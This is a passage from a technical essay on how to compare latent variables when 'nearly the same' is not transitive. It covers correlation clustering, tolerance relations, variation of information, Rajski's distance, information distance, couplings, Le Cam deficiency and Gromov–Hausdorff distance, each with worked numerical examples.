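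Finding the best partition is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every input unless P = NP. Researchers therefore look for algorithms that guarantee at most a fixed multiple of the minimum number of mistakes. Bansal, Blum and Chawla gave the first such guarantee, and *Four Algorithms for Correlation Clustering* (2022) puts their multiple at 17,429. Others soon reduced it to 4, and Ailon, Charikar and Newman reached 3 with a simple algorithm that picks an item at random, puts it in a class with every remaining item similar to it, removes the class and repeats. On our three thresholds, starting with A gives {A, B} and {C}, starting with C gives {A} and {B, C}, and starting with B gives {A, B, C}. Since the starting item is random, each of these three tied partitions comes up a third of the time.

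The best multiple is now 1.3865, plus an arbitrarily small excess. García-Soriano and Schohn obtained it in 2026, improving on the previous record of 1.485. They start from a linear program, the cluster LP, in which an item may belong partly to several classes as long as its shares add up to one. For example, B could belong half to {A, B} and half to {B, C}, with the other halves of A and C in {A} and {C}. This fractional solution has a total of one mistake, the same as the best true partition. On other inputs the fractional total is lower than any partition can achieve, and the algorithm must round the shares to whole memberships without adding too many mistakes. It also computes a lower bound on the minimum number of mistakes for the given input, so a user can check how far the result could be from the best.

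Further improvement is limited. Cao, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Cluster LP for Correlation Clustering*, found inputs for which the best partition makes about 4/3 as many mistakes as the fractional solution, so comparison with the cluster LP alone cannot give a guarantee below 4/3. They also proved that, whatever the method, guaranteeing a multiple below 24/23 (about 1.04) is NP-hard under randomized reductions.

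Keeping the number of mistakes within a small multiple of the minimum does not guarantee that the classes will resemble the best ones. Even an algorithm that always minimizes mistakes could group B with A for one user and with C for another.

### When nearness is only necessary, or only sufficient

Philosophers meet the same difficulty with criteria of identity, which state when two things count as one. For example, one criterion says that two samples have the same perceived colour exactly when people cannot tell them apart by looking. Identity is transitive, but indistinguishability by eye, like Poincaré's comparison of weights, is not. In proposals from 1986 and 1990, which De Clercq and Horsten discuss, Timothy Williamson proposed replacing such a criterion with an equivalence relation as close to it as possible. This relation can approximate the criterion from above or from below.

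The approximation from above is again the transitive closure, the smallest equivalence relation that contains the criterion. It suits someone who considers nearness sufficient for sameness, since it never separates a near pair. It is unique, but applied to perceived colours it would absurdly leave only one colour, because small steps lead from orange to yellow and on to every other colour.

An approximation from below is an equivalence relation that relates only near pairs and can't be enlarged without putting a far pair in the same class. It suits someone who considers nearness necessary for sameness, such as a translator who must never lose more than ε bits within a class. The three thresholds have two such approximations, {A, B} with {C} and {A} with {B, C}, and the relation gives no reason to prefer either. Williamson considered preferring the approximation with the fewest classes, but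 here both have two.

For infinite collections, the general proof that an approximation from below exists uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections without a rule for making them. The axiom isn't needed for the thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00, because that range can be cut into consecutive stretches, each as long as the tolerance allows. But the first stretch can end a little earlier, which shifts all the later cuts, so there are infinitely many solutions. Each solution also separates thresholds that are arbitrarily close together but lie on opposite sides of a cut.

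On a continuum of latents, the only partition that never separates two nearby latents is the one that puts them all in a single class. If there is more than one class, any chain of latents from one class to another must cross a boundary at some step, however short its steps are. The latents at the two ends of that step are near each other but in different classes. Rounding each latent to a nearby representative creates the same problem.

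De Clercq and Horsten object that nearness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for sameness. They therefore let an approximation both add and cut links, count each change as a mistake, and choose the approximation with the fewest mistakes, as Zahn did. In their example, every pair among a, b, c and d is related except a and b, and a fifth item e is related only to d. The approximation from above, which can only add links, merges all five items and makes four mistakes. The best approximation from below, which can only cut links, makes three, for instance by keeping only b, c and d together. Putting a, b, c and d in one class and e in another adds one link and cuts one, so it makes two mistakes. With larger groups, the advantage can be arbitrarily large.

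Williamson doubted that counting mistakes would help much, because the problem arises from a symmetrical situation, where two things are related to a third but not to each other. He is right about A, B and C. The partition {A, C} with {B} is the only one of the five that both adds and cuts links, and it is the worst. De Clercq and Horsten hope to remove most ties by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1 for how confident we are that the two items are related. Merging a pair of weight w then counts as a mistake of size 1 − w, and separating it counts as one of size w. García-Soriano and Schohn's guarantee extends to these weights, though their algorithm then has to use randomness.

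Weights do not remove ties that come from symmetry. If the thresholds are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and each neighbouring pair has weight 0.6 and the outer pair 0.3, then splitting off either end gives a penalty of 1.3. Merging everything and separating everything each give 1.5, so the two splits tie for the lowest penalty. For 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, weights based on distance could break the tie, but only through a difference of 0.0003 bits, which an error in estimating the latents could easily reverse.

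Another response is to keep all the tied approximations. Two things then count as definitely the same if every one of these puts them together, definitely different if none does, and undecided otherwise. With the two approximations from below, A and C are definitely different and the other two pairs are undecided. With the three partitions that have the fewest mistakes, all three pairs are undecided, so the repaired relation contains less information than the links did.

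These proposals also differ in how hard they are to compute. According to De Clercq and Horsten, fast algorithms can find some approximation from below, but finding one with the fewest classes is NP-complete, as is minimising mistakes. Minimising the number of links cut from below, a problem called cluster deletion, is also hard. *Cluster Deletion is as Hard to Approximate as Vertex Cover* (2026) shows that it is as difficult to approximate as vertex cover, an NP-hard problem that asks for the fewest points touching every link of a graph. De Clercq and Horsten concede that people can hardly be solving a problem this difficult when they settle on a criterion of identity, although simple algorithms find a best answer in most cases. An infinite relation may have no best approximation. They describe one, devised by Steven Delvaux, for which every approximation has a better one under their extended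 way of counting.

### Keeping the relation as it is

One can also keep the non-transitive relation and study an algebraic object built from it. Connes and van Suijlekom (2021) recommend this in *Tolerance relations and operator systems* because replacing a tolerance relation with its transitive closure discards crucial information, such as how far apart the ends of a chain are.

For finitely many latents, the construction uses all the matrices whose rows and columns correspond to the latents and whose entries are zero for every far pair. For A, B and C, these are the 3 × 3 matrices with zeros in the top right and bottom left corners. If the relation is an equivalence relation, the product of two such matrices has zeros in the same places. Here the top right entry of the product can be nonzero, because it is the first matrix's entry for A and B multiplied by the second's entry for B and C.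 The matrices form an operator system, which contains the identity matrix and is closed under addition, scaling and conjugate transposition, but not under multiplication.

The failure of transitivity can then be measured. When the links connect the whole collection, Connes and van Suijlekom define the propagation number as the number of factors one must multiply to reach every matrix, and prove that it equals the largest number of links separating any two latents. It is 2 for A, B and C, and 40 for the forty steps from T(0.50) to T(0.90) at ε = 0.08. The transitive closure gives a single class in both cases.

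We can also test transitivity with a matrix that has a 1 for each near pair, including each latent paired with itself, and a 0 for each far pair. The relation is an equivalence relation exactly when this matrix is positive semidefinite. This means that if we give each latent any real weight, multiply each entry by the weights of its row and column, and add the results, the sum is never negative. For A, B and C, where only A and C are far apart, the weights 1, −1 and 1 give a sum of −1, so the relation is not transitive.

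In *Tolerance Relations and Quantization*, D'Andrea, Landi and Lizzi (2021) keep the matrices closed under multiplication by setting the forbidden entries of each product to zero. This modified product is associative exactly when the relation is an equivalence relation. Associativity fails here for the matrices representing the steps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to B. Starting with the first two gives the step from A to C, which is forbidden and set to zero, so the whole product is zero. Starting with the last two gives the step from B to itself, and the whole product is then the step from A to B.

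Neither construction assigns a class to B. They preserve the links, but they don't give a modeller a set of distinct latents to count or name.

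## How far apart are two latent variables in one model?

Two latents are ε-isomorphic when the distance d between them, the larger of their two conditional entropies, is at most ε. For latents with thresholds 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the yes-or-no answers at ε = 0.08 conflict, but the distances are consistent. Using the distances avoids having to decide which class the middle latent belongs to.

The triangle inequality, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C), is a weaker form of transitivity that still holds. It implies that d(A,C) and d(B,C) differ by at most d(A,B) for any latent C, which limits the error from substituting B for A. Replacing T(0.50) with T(0.51) therefore changes the distance to any other latent by at most 0.071 bits.

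If d(A,B) and d(B,C) are both zero, d(A,C) must be zero too, so being at distance zero is an equivalence relation. We can merge each equivalence class into a single point. The distance between two merged points does not depend on which members we measure from, because latents at distance zero from each other are equally far from everything else. Merging turns a pseudometric, which allows different objects to be at distance zero, into a metric, which does not. A distance built from H(A|B) and H(B|A) is zero exactly when A and B are isomorphic, so merging at distance zero recovers the exact quotient and also gives the distances between its elements.

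### Variation of information

The best-known distance of this kind adds the two conditional entropies:

D(A,B) = H(A|B) + H(B|A).

This is the variation of information. One term counts the bits that someone loses by giving up A for B, and the other counts the bits gained. Because H(A|B) = H(A,B) − H(B), we can also write it as

D(A,B) = 2H(A,B) − H(A) − H(B) = H(A,B) − I(A;B).

D is never negative, because neither conditional entropy is. It is zero only when both are zero, which is the definition of isomorphism. D is symmetric because swapping A and B only changes the order of the sum. We get the triangle inequality by adding the one-sided inequality H(A|C) ≤ H(A|B) + H(B|C) to its counterpart for the translation from A to C, H(C|A) ≤ H(C|B) + H(B|A).

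For the three thresholds, D is 0.142 bits for each neighbouring pair and 0.243 bits for the outer pair, while the two steps total 0.283 bits. The excess of 0.04 bits is the 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the middle latent, counted once for each direction of translation. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* shows that, in general, the two steps sum to the direct distance if and only if A and C together determine B and are independent once B is known. The pair (A,C) always meets this condition when used as B. The route from A to C that first adds everything C contains and then discards what came only from A is therefore no longer than the direct distance.

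The distance from any latent to a constant is the latent's entropy. More generally, H(A) and H(B) differ by at most D(A,B), as do H(A|X1) and H(B|X1). These quantities are therefore equal for isomorphic latents and nearly equal for nearby ones. Suppose B is the estimate of the plate's state that is wrong on one morning in a hundred, with errors independent of the sensor's. Then D(A,B) is 0.16 bits, and the uncertainty left after the first reading is 0.469 bits for A and 0.494 bits for B, a difference of 0.025 bits.

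The meet in Shannon's lattice is not stable in this way. The sensor that errs once in a million mornings is only 0.00004 bits from the state of the plate, yet their meet is still a constant. So statements about what two latents determine in common may not carry over to nearby latents, even though statements about entropies do.

Researchers in several fields arrived at this distance separately. Shannon noted in his 1953 paper that it turns his lattice into a metric space. In ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that preserve a probability distribution, the distance is named after Vladimir Rokhlin, and mathematicians still use it. *The equivalence of precompactness, zero maximal pattern entropy and bounded mean complexity* (2026) defines the Rokhlin metric on finite partitions after merging equivalent ones, as described above for variables at distance zero. The physicist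 James Crutchfield also started from classes of sources that differ only by recoding. In *Information and Its Metric* (1990), he treated these classes as points in a metric space, with entropy as length. The current name comes from the statistician Marina Meilă's *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, which uses the distance to compare two ways of grouping the same data.

According to the ergodic theory paper *Krieger's finite generator theorem for actions of countable groups III* (2017), the partitions with countably many parts and finite entropy also form a complete space, so any sequence of latents that get ever closer to one another converges to a latent in the space. For example, if we start with the state of the plate and append coins with entropies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 bits and so on, the resulting latents converge to one that records the plate and every toss and has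 2 bits of entropy in all. *Complementability and maximality in different contexts* (2018) shows that latents with finitely many values come arbitrarily close to every latent in the space. The proof keeps the first n values and lumps the rest together, which loses less and less information as n grows.

### Taking the larger entropy, or dividing by the total

Like their sum D, the larger of the two conditional entropies is a metric on the classes. This is the distance d used for the tolerance, and it measures how many bits the harder of the two translations needs. It satisfies D/2 ≤ d ≤ D.

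Both are absolute measures. A relative one divides by the total information in the two latents, as C. Rajski proposed:

R(A,B) = D(A,B) / H(A,B) = 1 − I(A;B) / H(A,B).

R lies between 0 and 1, with R = 0 for isomorphic latents and R = 1 for independent latents that are not constant. For two constants, R is zero by convention. If we draw A and B as overlapping regions whose areas are their entropies, R is the share of the combined area that belongs to only one of them.

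It is not obvious that dividing preserves the triangle inequality, since each pair has its own denominator. Horibe's proof, which *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* follows, treats one direction of translation at a time. The fraction H(A|C)/H(A,C) has the form x/(x + H(C)), which increases with x. We may therefore replace H(A|C) with its upper bound H(A|B) + H(B|C), which makes the denominator H(A|B) + H(B,C). That denominator is at least as large as H(A,B) and at least as large as H(B,C). Splitting the fraction in two and shrinking each denominator accordingly gives

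H(A|C)/H(A,C) ≤ H(A|B)/H(A,B) + H(B|C)/H(B,C),

and adding the same inequality for the other direction completes the proof.

The thresholds T(0.50) and T(0.90) show how the measures compare. The two translations take 0.89 and 0.36 bits, so the larger conditional entropy is 0.89 bits and the variation of information is 1.25 bits. Dividing the variation of information by the joint entropy, 1.36 bits, gives an R of 0.92. By this measure the two latents are nearly independent, and they share only 0.11 bits.

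The table also includes a relative measure, which divides the larger conditional entropy by the larger of the two latents' own entropies. Dividing matters most when comparing pairs of latents that differ in size. Suppose one modeller's latent is (A, F), the state of the plate and a fair coin, and another's is (A, G), the same state and a separate fair coin. Each latent has 2 bits, and knowing one leaves 1 bit of the other undetermined. The same is true of two latents that have a million bits each and share all but one. The relative measure is 1/2 for the first pair and one millionth for the second.

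| Pair of latents | Variation of information | Larger entropy | Rajski's distance | Larger entropy, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(0.50) and T(0.90) | 1.25 bits | 0.89 bits | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 2 bits each, sharing 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 bits each, sharing 999,999 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |

The absolute measures do not distinguish the pair of small latents from the pair of large ones, but the relative measures put the small latents far apart and the large ones very close together. T(0.50) and T(0.90) are closer to each other than the two small latents are when measured in bits, but farther apart on both relative scales.

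Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues (2008), in *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information*, argue for relative distances with a similar example. A thousand shared bits is a lot for two objects of a thousand bits each but very little for two objects of a million bits each. They wanted to compare single items with whole clusters, and cluster size would have biased an absolute measure. They prove that both relative versions are metrics and that the one based on the larger entropy never exceeds Rajski's.

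Someone translating between latents may still prefer to measure the distance in bits rather than as a fraction of the latents' size. When one bit is missing, supplying it takes the same amount of information whether the latents have a million bits each or only two, and that bit could be the only one anyone needs.

### What a bounded distance gives up

Normalising also has a mathematical drawback. In *Comparing Clusterings*, Meilă (2005) considered three desirable properties of a distance. First, it fits the lattice, meaning that lengths add up when one refines a latent in stages or goes from one latent to another through their pair. Second, it is convexly additive, meaning that if two latents differ only in how they subdivide the values of a coarser latent, their distance is the probability-weighted average of the distances within those values. Third, it is bounded. She proved that no distance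 has all three properties if it is symmetric, depends only on proportions, and doesn't shrink as the number of equally likely values grows.

To see why, let h be the distance from a constant to one fair coin toss. A latent that records two tosses refines a latent that records one. By convex additivity, the distance between those two latents is the average of h for heads and h for tails, which is h. By additivity along refinements, two tosses are then 2h from a constant, and m tosses are mh from it. Unless h is zero, this distance exceeds any bound for large enough m. Meilă's full theorem is stronger, stating that the variation of information is the only distance, apart from the choice of unit, that meets her conditions without the bound.

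When distance is measured by the larger of the two conditional entropies, the distances from two variables to their pair need not add up to the distance between them. For example, (A, F) and (A, G) are 1 bit apart by this measure, but each is also 1 bit from (A, F, G), so the route through the pair is 2 bits long.

Rajski's distance keeps that property but is not additive along refinements. The state of the plate is at distance 1 from a constant and ½ from (A, F), so additivity would put (A, F) at distance 1½ from the constant, but the distance is 1. Every latent that varies at all is at distance 1 from a constant. For example, T(0.9999), which is "yes" on one morning in ten thousand, is 0.0015 bits from the constant T(1.00), but Rajski's distance between them is 1. As the threshold approaches 1.00, the distance in bits approaches zero while Rajski's distance stays at 1.

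R also lacks convex additivity. Suppose one latent records the state of the plate, and another records the same state plus, on hot mornings only, a fair coin toss. The variation of information between them is half a bit, and R is 0.33. If both latents also record the same ten tosses on cold mornings, the variation of information is unchanged, because they still differ only on hot mornings, but R falls to 0.08. Two modellers could therefore bring their latents arbitrarily close on the relative scale by adding shared detail unrelated to their disagreement.

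Simovici (2007), in *Metric-Entropy Pairs on Lattices*, replaces entropy with another function η in the formula 2η(A,B) − η(A) − η(B) and asks when the result obeys the triangle inequality. It does exactly when η never decreases as a latent becomes more informative and is submodular, which means that η of the join plus η of the meet is at most η(A) + η(B). One such function is the probability that a latent takes different values on two mornings picked at random. The corresponding distance is the probability that exactly one of the two latents differs between the mornings, which is 0.48 for T(0.50) and T(0.90). Meilă discusses this distance as the Mirkin metric. It is bounded and fits the lattice, so it can't be convexly additive. A difference confined to half of all mornings counts for a quarter of its full size, because both mornings must fall in that half.

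### Distances between individual strings

Entropies are averages over a probability distribution, but sometimes there is no agreed distribution, only two particular records, such as the values that two latents took on the same thousand mornings. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) defines a distance for this case. In place of H(A|B), it uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string x when given the string y. If the records come from the plate and from the estimate that errs once in a hundred mornings, K(x|y) is typically about 81 bits plus a small overhead, which matches 0.081 bits per morning.

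The information distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that computes x from y and also y from x. A single program can often do both using fewer bits than two separate programs would need. Suppose x and y each record a thousand independent coin tosses, and a third string marks the positions where they differ. Flipping the marked tosses turns x into y, and it also turns y into x. The third string has a thousand bits, whereas two translations that shared nothing would take two thousand. Bennett and colleagues proved that such sharing is always possible, so the information distance equals the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), apart from a logarithmic term.

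*Information Distance Revisited* (Bauwens, 2018) gives a short proof for a simpler version of complexity, in which programs need not mark their own end. Two strings are linked if each can be computed from the other by a program of fewer than n bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such programs, so each string has fewer than 2ⁿ links. We can colour the links one at a time so that no two links at the same string share a colour. Each new link meets fewer than 2ⁿ others at each end, so 2ⁿ⁺¹ colours are enough, and n + 1 bits can name any of them. Given either string and the colour of the link between them, a computer can find the other string, so the colour's name is a program that works in both directions.

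The sum K(x|y) + K(y|x) is the counterpart of the variation of information. Up to a logarithmic term, it equals the smallest number of irreversible bit operations needed to turn x into y if the computer doesn't keep the program afterwards.

The larger complexity satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant that depends on the programming language. To get from x to z, a computer can run the program from x to y and then the one from y to z, and the constant covers the instructions for combining them. Adding the constant to every distance between different strings makes the inequality exact, because the route through y then includes it twice and the direct route once. The constant bound requires programs that mark their own end. Without them, the computer needs extra bits to find where one program stops, and Bauwens shows that no constant covers these bits, although a logarithmic term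 does. He also refutes a published claim that the length of the shortest two-way program matches the larger complexity to within a constant. The claim holds only for strings at least a logarithmic distance apart.

These terms are harmless for long records, but a constant of even a few bits makes the distance useless for comparing values like 0.071 and 0.122 bits.

Information distance is universal. Bennett and colleagues consider all metrics on strings that a computer can approximate from above and that limit how many strings can be close to any given string. The information distance between two strings exceeds their distance under any of these metrics by at most a constant. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photograph and its negative, which are as far apart as possible if one counts differing pixels. Their information distance is small because a very short program converts either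 into the other.

No program can compute K exactly, but any file compressor gives an upper bound. Kraskov and colleagues used compressors to estimate Rajski's distance between the mitochondrial DNA of 34 mammals, and built a family tree by repeatedly joining the closest sequences. The tree grouped all the primates together but placed the guinea pig next to a bat. They attribute the success to normalisation, which corrects for sequence length. The original sequences had similar lengths, but joined sequences are longer and so share more information even when they are not closely related.

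### Where bits mislead

Distances in bits work poorly for continuous latents. Suppose one modeller's latent is U, uniform between 0 and 1, and another's is U plus noise spread evenly over an interval of width 0.001 (with values past 1 wrapping round to 0). The two never differ by more than 0.0005. If we round both to the nearest millionth, someone who knows U still has about a thousand candidates for the noisy value, so each translation takes about 10 bits. Rounding to the nearest billionth leaves about a million candidates, so each translation takes about 20 bits. Without rounding, the distance is infinite however narrow we make the interval, though it would be zero if there were no noise at all.

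Rajski's distance stays finite but becomes uninformative as the resolution gets finer. The latents' mutual information stays at about 10 bits while their joint entropy grows, so R rises from 0.67 at a resolution of one millionth to 0.80 at one billionth and tends to 1, the value for independent latents. Kraskov and colleagues found no principled way to fix the resolution, so for continuous variables they divide the mutual information by the total number of dimensions, which gives about 5 bits here. This score can rank pairs of latents by similarity, but it is infinite for an exact relabelling, so it can't be used to form the quotient by grouping latents at distance zero.

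Irrelevant noise also makes distances between discrete latents misleading. Suppose one latent is the state of the plate, a second is a constant, and a third records the state and two fair coin tosses. The constant is 1 bit from the state and the third latent is 2 bits from it, even though the constant carries no information about the sensors' readings and the third latent predicts them exactly as well as the state does. Rajski's distance ranks the two correctly, at 1 for the constant and 0.67 for the latent with the coins. With a thousand coins, however, the second figure rises to 0.999, although the predictions are still the same.

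Distance in bits also doesn't measure how much a difference matters in practice. Suppose that on one morning in a thousand, independently of its temperature, the plate carries a dangerous electric current. Adding to the latent A whether the current is present moves it by only 0.011 bits, while adding a fair coin flip moves it by a whole bit. At ε = 0.08, the latent with the current counts as the same as A and the latent with the coin flip does not, although anyone who has to touch the plate would care about the current and not the coin.

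Distance in bits also doesn't depend on how far apart the values of a latent are. Suppose the latent is the wind direction in whole degrees, with all 360 equally likely. One estimate is correct half the time and one degree too high otherwise, while another is correct half the time and points the opposite way otherwise. In both cases, knowing the estimate leaves two equally likely true directions, and knowing the true direction leaves two equally likely estimates. Each estimate is therefore 2 bits from the truth, though only the first is useful for sailing.

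Computer scientists had already dealt with a similar problem in Markov processes, systems in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Exact bisimilarity (ε = 0) is an equivalence relation, but a tiny change in a probability can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar. With a larger ε, ε-bisimilarity need not be transitive. Bisimulation metrics replace the tolerance with a distance that is zero only for exactly bisimilar states. If three states lead to success with probabilities 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and otherwise to failure, the distances are 0.01 between neighbours and 0.02 between the outer states.

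For processes with rewards, the distance between two states is the difference in their immediate rewards plus a discounted term for the difference in where they lead. To calculate that term, one pairs the possible next states of one with those of the other, weighted by probability, so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Since the distance appears in its own definition, one starts from zero everywhere and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The total discounted reward expected from two states then differs by at most the distance between them. A coin flip that never affects a reward adds nothing to the distance, and a rare danger adds to it in proportion to its probability and the harm it does. The distance depends on the rewards, which someone must specify first, so two states that are close under one set of rewards may be far apart under another.

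## How can latent variables in different models be compared?

The distances in bits all require a joint distribution for A and B, which exists when both latents are in the same model. But when two modellers work separately, one model specifies how A relates to the readings and the other specifies how B relates to them, and neither specifies how often A is hot when B is 1.

If both models predict the same observables X, we can build a joint distribution by drawing X, then drawing A from P(A|X) and B from P(B|X) independently. This agrees with both models, but it makes even identical latents look different. Suppose both modellers use the state of the plate as their latent, measured by its two sensors. Whenever the readings disagree, A and B are drawn as independent fair coin tosses, and overall they differ on 11% of mornings. Each latent then takes 0.50 bits to specify given the other. This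 figure approaches zero only if the readings nearly determine the state.

### The closest coupling

A coupling of two variables A and B is a joint distribution that preserves the distribution of each. *A Metric Between Probability Distributions on Finite Sets of Different Cardinalities* defines the distance between A and B as the smallest variation of information that any coupling gives them. Since H(A) and H(B) are fixed, the coupling that achieves this minimum also has the lowest joint entropy and the highest mutual information.

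For example, suppose one variable is true with probability 0.3 and false otherwise, and another is heads with probability 0.8 and tails otherwise. If we pair true with heads as often as possible, the variables are 1.37 bits apart. If we pair true with tails as often as possible, they are only 0.71 bits apart, which is the minimum. The symbols themselves give no reason to prefer either pairing.

The triangle inequality still holds after minimising over couplings. We can draw B, and then draw A and C independently given B, each according to its best coupling with B. This gives a joint distribution of all three variables in which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The distance under the best coupling of A with C is no larger, so it satisfies the same bound.

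However, the distance is zero whenever the probabilities of one variable are a rearrangement of the other's. The plate is hot on half of all mornings, so its state is at distance zero from every fair coin, even one unrelated to the plate. The problem also arises within a single model. T(0.10) is "no" on the coldest tenth of mornings, and T(0.90) is "yes" on the hottest tenth. Each latent has one value with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, so their distance is zero, even though the variation of information between them is 0.91 bits under their actual joint distribution.

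The closest coupling gives the minimum variation of information between two latents, and the true value is at least this large whatever their joint distribution is. If the minimum is positive, the latents can't be relabellings of each other, but if it is zero, they may or may not be.

Finding the minimum is also hard in general. *On the Entropy of Couplings* (Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk, 2013) proves this by reduction from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Suppose we couple a fair coin with a latent whose values have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The joint entropy can't be lower than the latent's entropy, and equals it only if the latent determines the coin. This requires dividing the four values into two groups with probability 0.5 each. Here the groups are 0.1 with 0.4 and 0.2 with 0.3, but with a long list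 of values, finding such a division is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found the best coupling would also find the division.

The minimum joint entropy of two yes-or-no latents has a simple formula, and larger latents have good approximations. *Minimum-Entropy Couplings and their Applications* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm for finding a coupling whose joint entropy is at most one bit above the minimum. Because the variation of information includes twice the joint entropy, the error in the distance can reach two bits. This error is negligible for latents with thousands of bits of entropy, but it is larger than the entropy of the plate's state.

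### Imitating one latent from the other

The closest coupling uses only the latents' probabilities, so it ignores what the latents are about. If both models predict the same observables X, we can instead treat each latent as a noisy report on X. In Blackwell's order, one latent is at least as good as another if someone who holds the first can imitate the second. Unless the two are equivalent, the order shows only which is better, or that neither is. In the 1960s, the statistician Lucien Le Cam replaced it with a number that measures how badly the imitation fails.

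*Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) introduces the idea with two ways to estimate the half-life of carbon-14. One physicist counts the decays in two hours, and another measures the time until a million atoms have decayed. The first gets a whole number and the second a duration, but both results give information about the same unknown quantity, so we can ask how well one experiment's data can substitute for the other's. For latents, X takes the place of the unknown quantity.

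The definition measures errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let K be a rule that takes a value of A, possibly tosses some coins, and outputs a value of B. The rule may not look at X. The deficiency of A with respect to B is

δ(A,B) = min over K of max over x ‖K P(A|x) − P(B|x)‖,

where K P(A|x) is the distribution of the rule's output when the observables are x. It is the worst error of the best imitation. Since imitating B from A may be easy when imitating A from B is hard, the Le Cam distance Δ(A,B) is the larger of δ(A,B) and δ(B,A).

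Let B be an estimate of the plate's state that is wrong on one morning in a hundred, independently of the sensors. Someone who knows A can imitate B perfectly by reversing A with probability 0.01, so δ(A,B) = 0. Someone who knows only B cannot imitate A perfectly. After two high readings, the plate is hot with probability 0.988, while B is 1 with probability 0.978. No rule applied to B can remove this error entirely, and using B unchanged gives the smallest error, so δ(B,A) is 0.0098. The Le Cam distance is therefore about 0.01.

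A fair coin unrelated to the plate no longer counts as the same latent as the plate's state. The best someone with only the coin can do is output hot and cold with equal probability, which is off by 0.49 when both readings are high. The plate's state with a coin attached is at distance zero from the state alone, as Blackwell's order requires.

These numbers also measure losses in decisions. Suppose two people, one who knows A and one who knows B, must act before the readings come in, and each loses between 0 and 1 depending on the readings and the action. By a theorem of Le Cam, for any strategy used by the person who knows B, the person who knows A has one whose expected loss is at most δ(A,B) higher for every x. In our example, someone who has to use the 1% estimate instead of the true state has a strategy that loses at most 0.0098 more on average.

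When one imitation follows another, their errors at most add. Suppose K turns A into an imitation of B with an error of at most δ₁, and L turns B into an imitation of C with an error of at most δ₂. If we run K and then L, L's input is distributed only approximately like B. But processing two distributions by the same rule can't make them easier to tell apart, so L's output is within δ₁ of what it would be for the true B. The output for the true B is within δ₂ of C. So δ(A,C) ≤ δ(A,B) + δ(B,C), and the same inequality holds for Δ. Calling latents the same when Δ ≤ ε therefore again gives a tolerance relation, and latents k steps apart also differ by at most kε.

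If the latents have finitely many values, some rule attains the minimum in the definition, so distance zero means that each latent can imitate the other exactly, which is Blackwell's equivalence. *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes that merging everything at distance zero turns Δ into a proper metric. This quotient is the coarser of the two described at the start.

The definition can be too strict because it takes the worst case over x. Suppose the observable is the exact temperature of the plate. The latents T(0.50) and T(0.51) differ on only 1% of mornings, but on those mornings someone who knows only T(0.50) sees the same "yes" as on all the warmer ones. If they always guess "yes" for T(0.51), they are certain to be wrong at those temperatures, and if they always guess "no", they are certain to be wrong at the warmer ones. Tossing a fair coin gives the smallest worst-case error,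 which is ½. The Le Cam distance is ½ for any two different thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, however close they are. If we average the error over X instead of taking the maximum, the deficiency here is 0.01. The argument for adding errors still works as long as both models give the observables the same distribution.

Le Cam's distance is rarely easy to calculate for continuous data, as Mariucci points out, and statisticians usually use upper bounds instead. When the data take finitely many values, computers can find the best rule efficiently by linear programming. The distance is again hard to calculate for learned representations. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025), which applies deficiency to transferring a model from one kind of data to another, restricts K to a family of trainable functions and uses a substitute to estimate the total variation distance. Its guarantees therefore hold only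 if that family contains a good enough rule and the estimate converges.

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) considers a controller that sees a learned summary of a system instead of its full state. For a specified decision problem, using the summary is harmless exactly when it does not raise the lowest achievable expected loss. This condition is much weaker than Blackwell's, which covers every decision problem, but a summary that meets it for one task may not meet it for another.

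### Comparing shapes

If two models have different observables, imitation has no common reference, but we can still compare how the values of each latent are arranged relative to one another. This requires a distance between values, and a natural choice is the total variation distance between their predictions, P(X|λ) and P(X|λ′). When the plate is hot, both sensors read high with probability 0.81 and both read low with probability 0.01. When it is cold, these probabilities swap. The two predictions are 0.80 apart, so the latent A becomes a space of two points separated by that distance. Attaching a fair coin to A gives four values, but the coin does not change the predictions, so merging points at distance zero leaves the same two-point space.

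We compare two such spaces by matching their points. A correspondence is a set of pairs, each with one point from each space, in which every point of both spaces appears at least once. A point may have several partners, so the spaces can have different numbers of points. The distortion of a correspondence is the largest difference |d(λ,λ′) − d(μ,μ′)| over all choices of two of its pairs (λ,μ) and (λ′,μ′). The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion among all correspondences.

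The plate's state and its 1% estimate each have two values. The predictions from the state's two values lie 0.8 apart, while those from the estimate's are slightly less extreme and lie 0.784 apart. Matching hot with 1 and cold with 0 changes this distance by 0.016, and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half that change, or 0.008.

Correspondences can be chained, like couplings. If one correspondence matches λ with μ and another matches μ with ν, we can match λ with ν, and the resulting change in distance is at most the sum of the two changes. This gives the triangle inequality.

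A latent with a continuous range of values can form an interval. Suppose there is only one sensor, and its probability of reading high rises with the plate's temperature. This probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 in one model and from 0.1 to 0.9 in another. The total variation distance between two predictions is the difference between their probabilities, so the latents are intervals of length 0.6 and 0.8.

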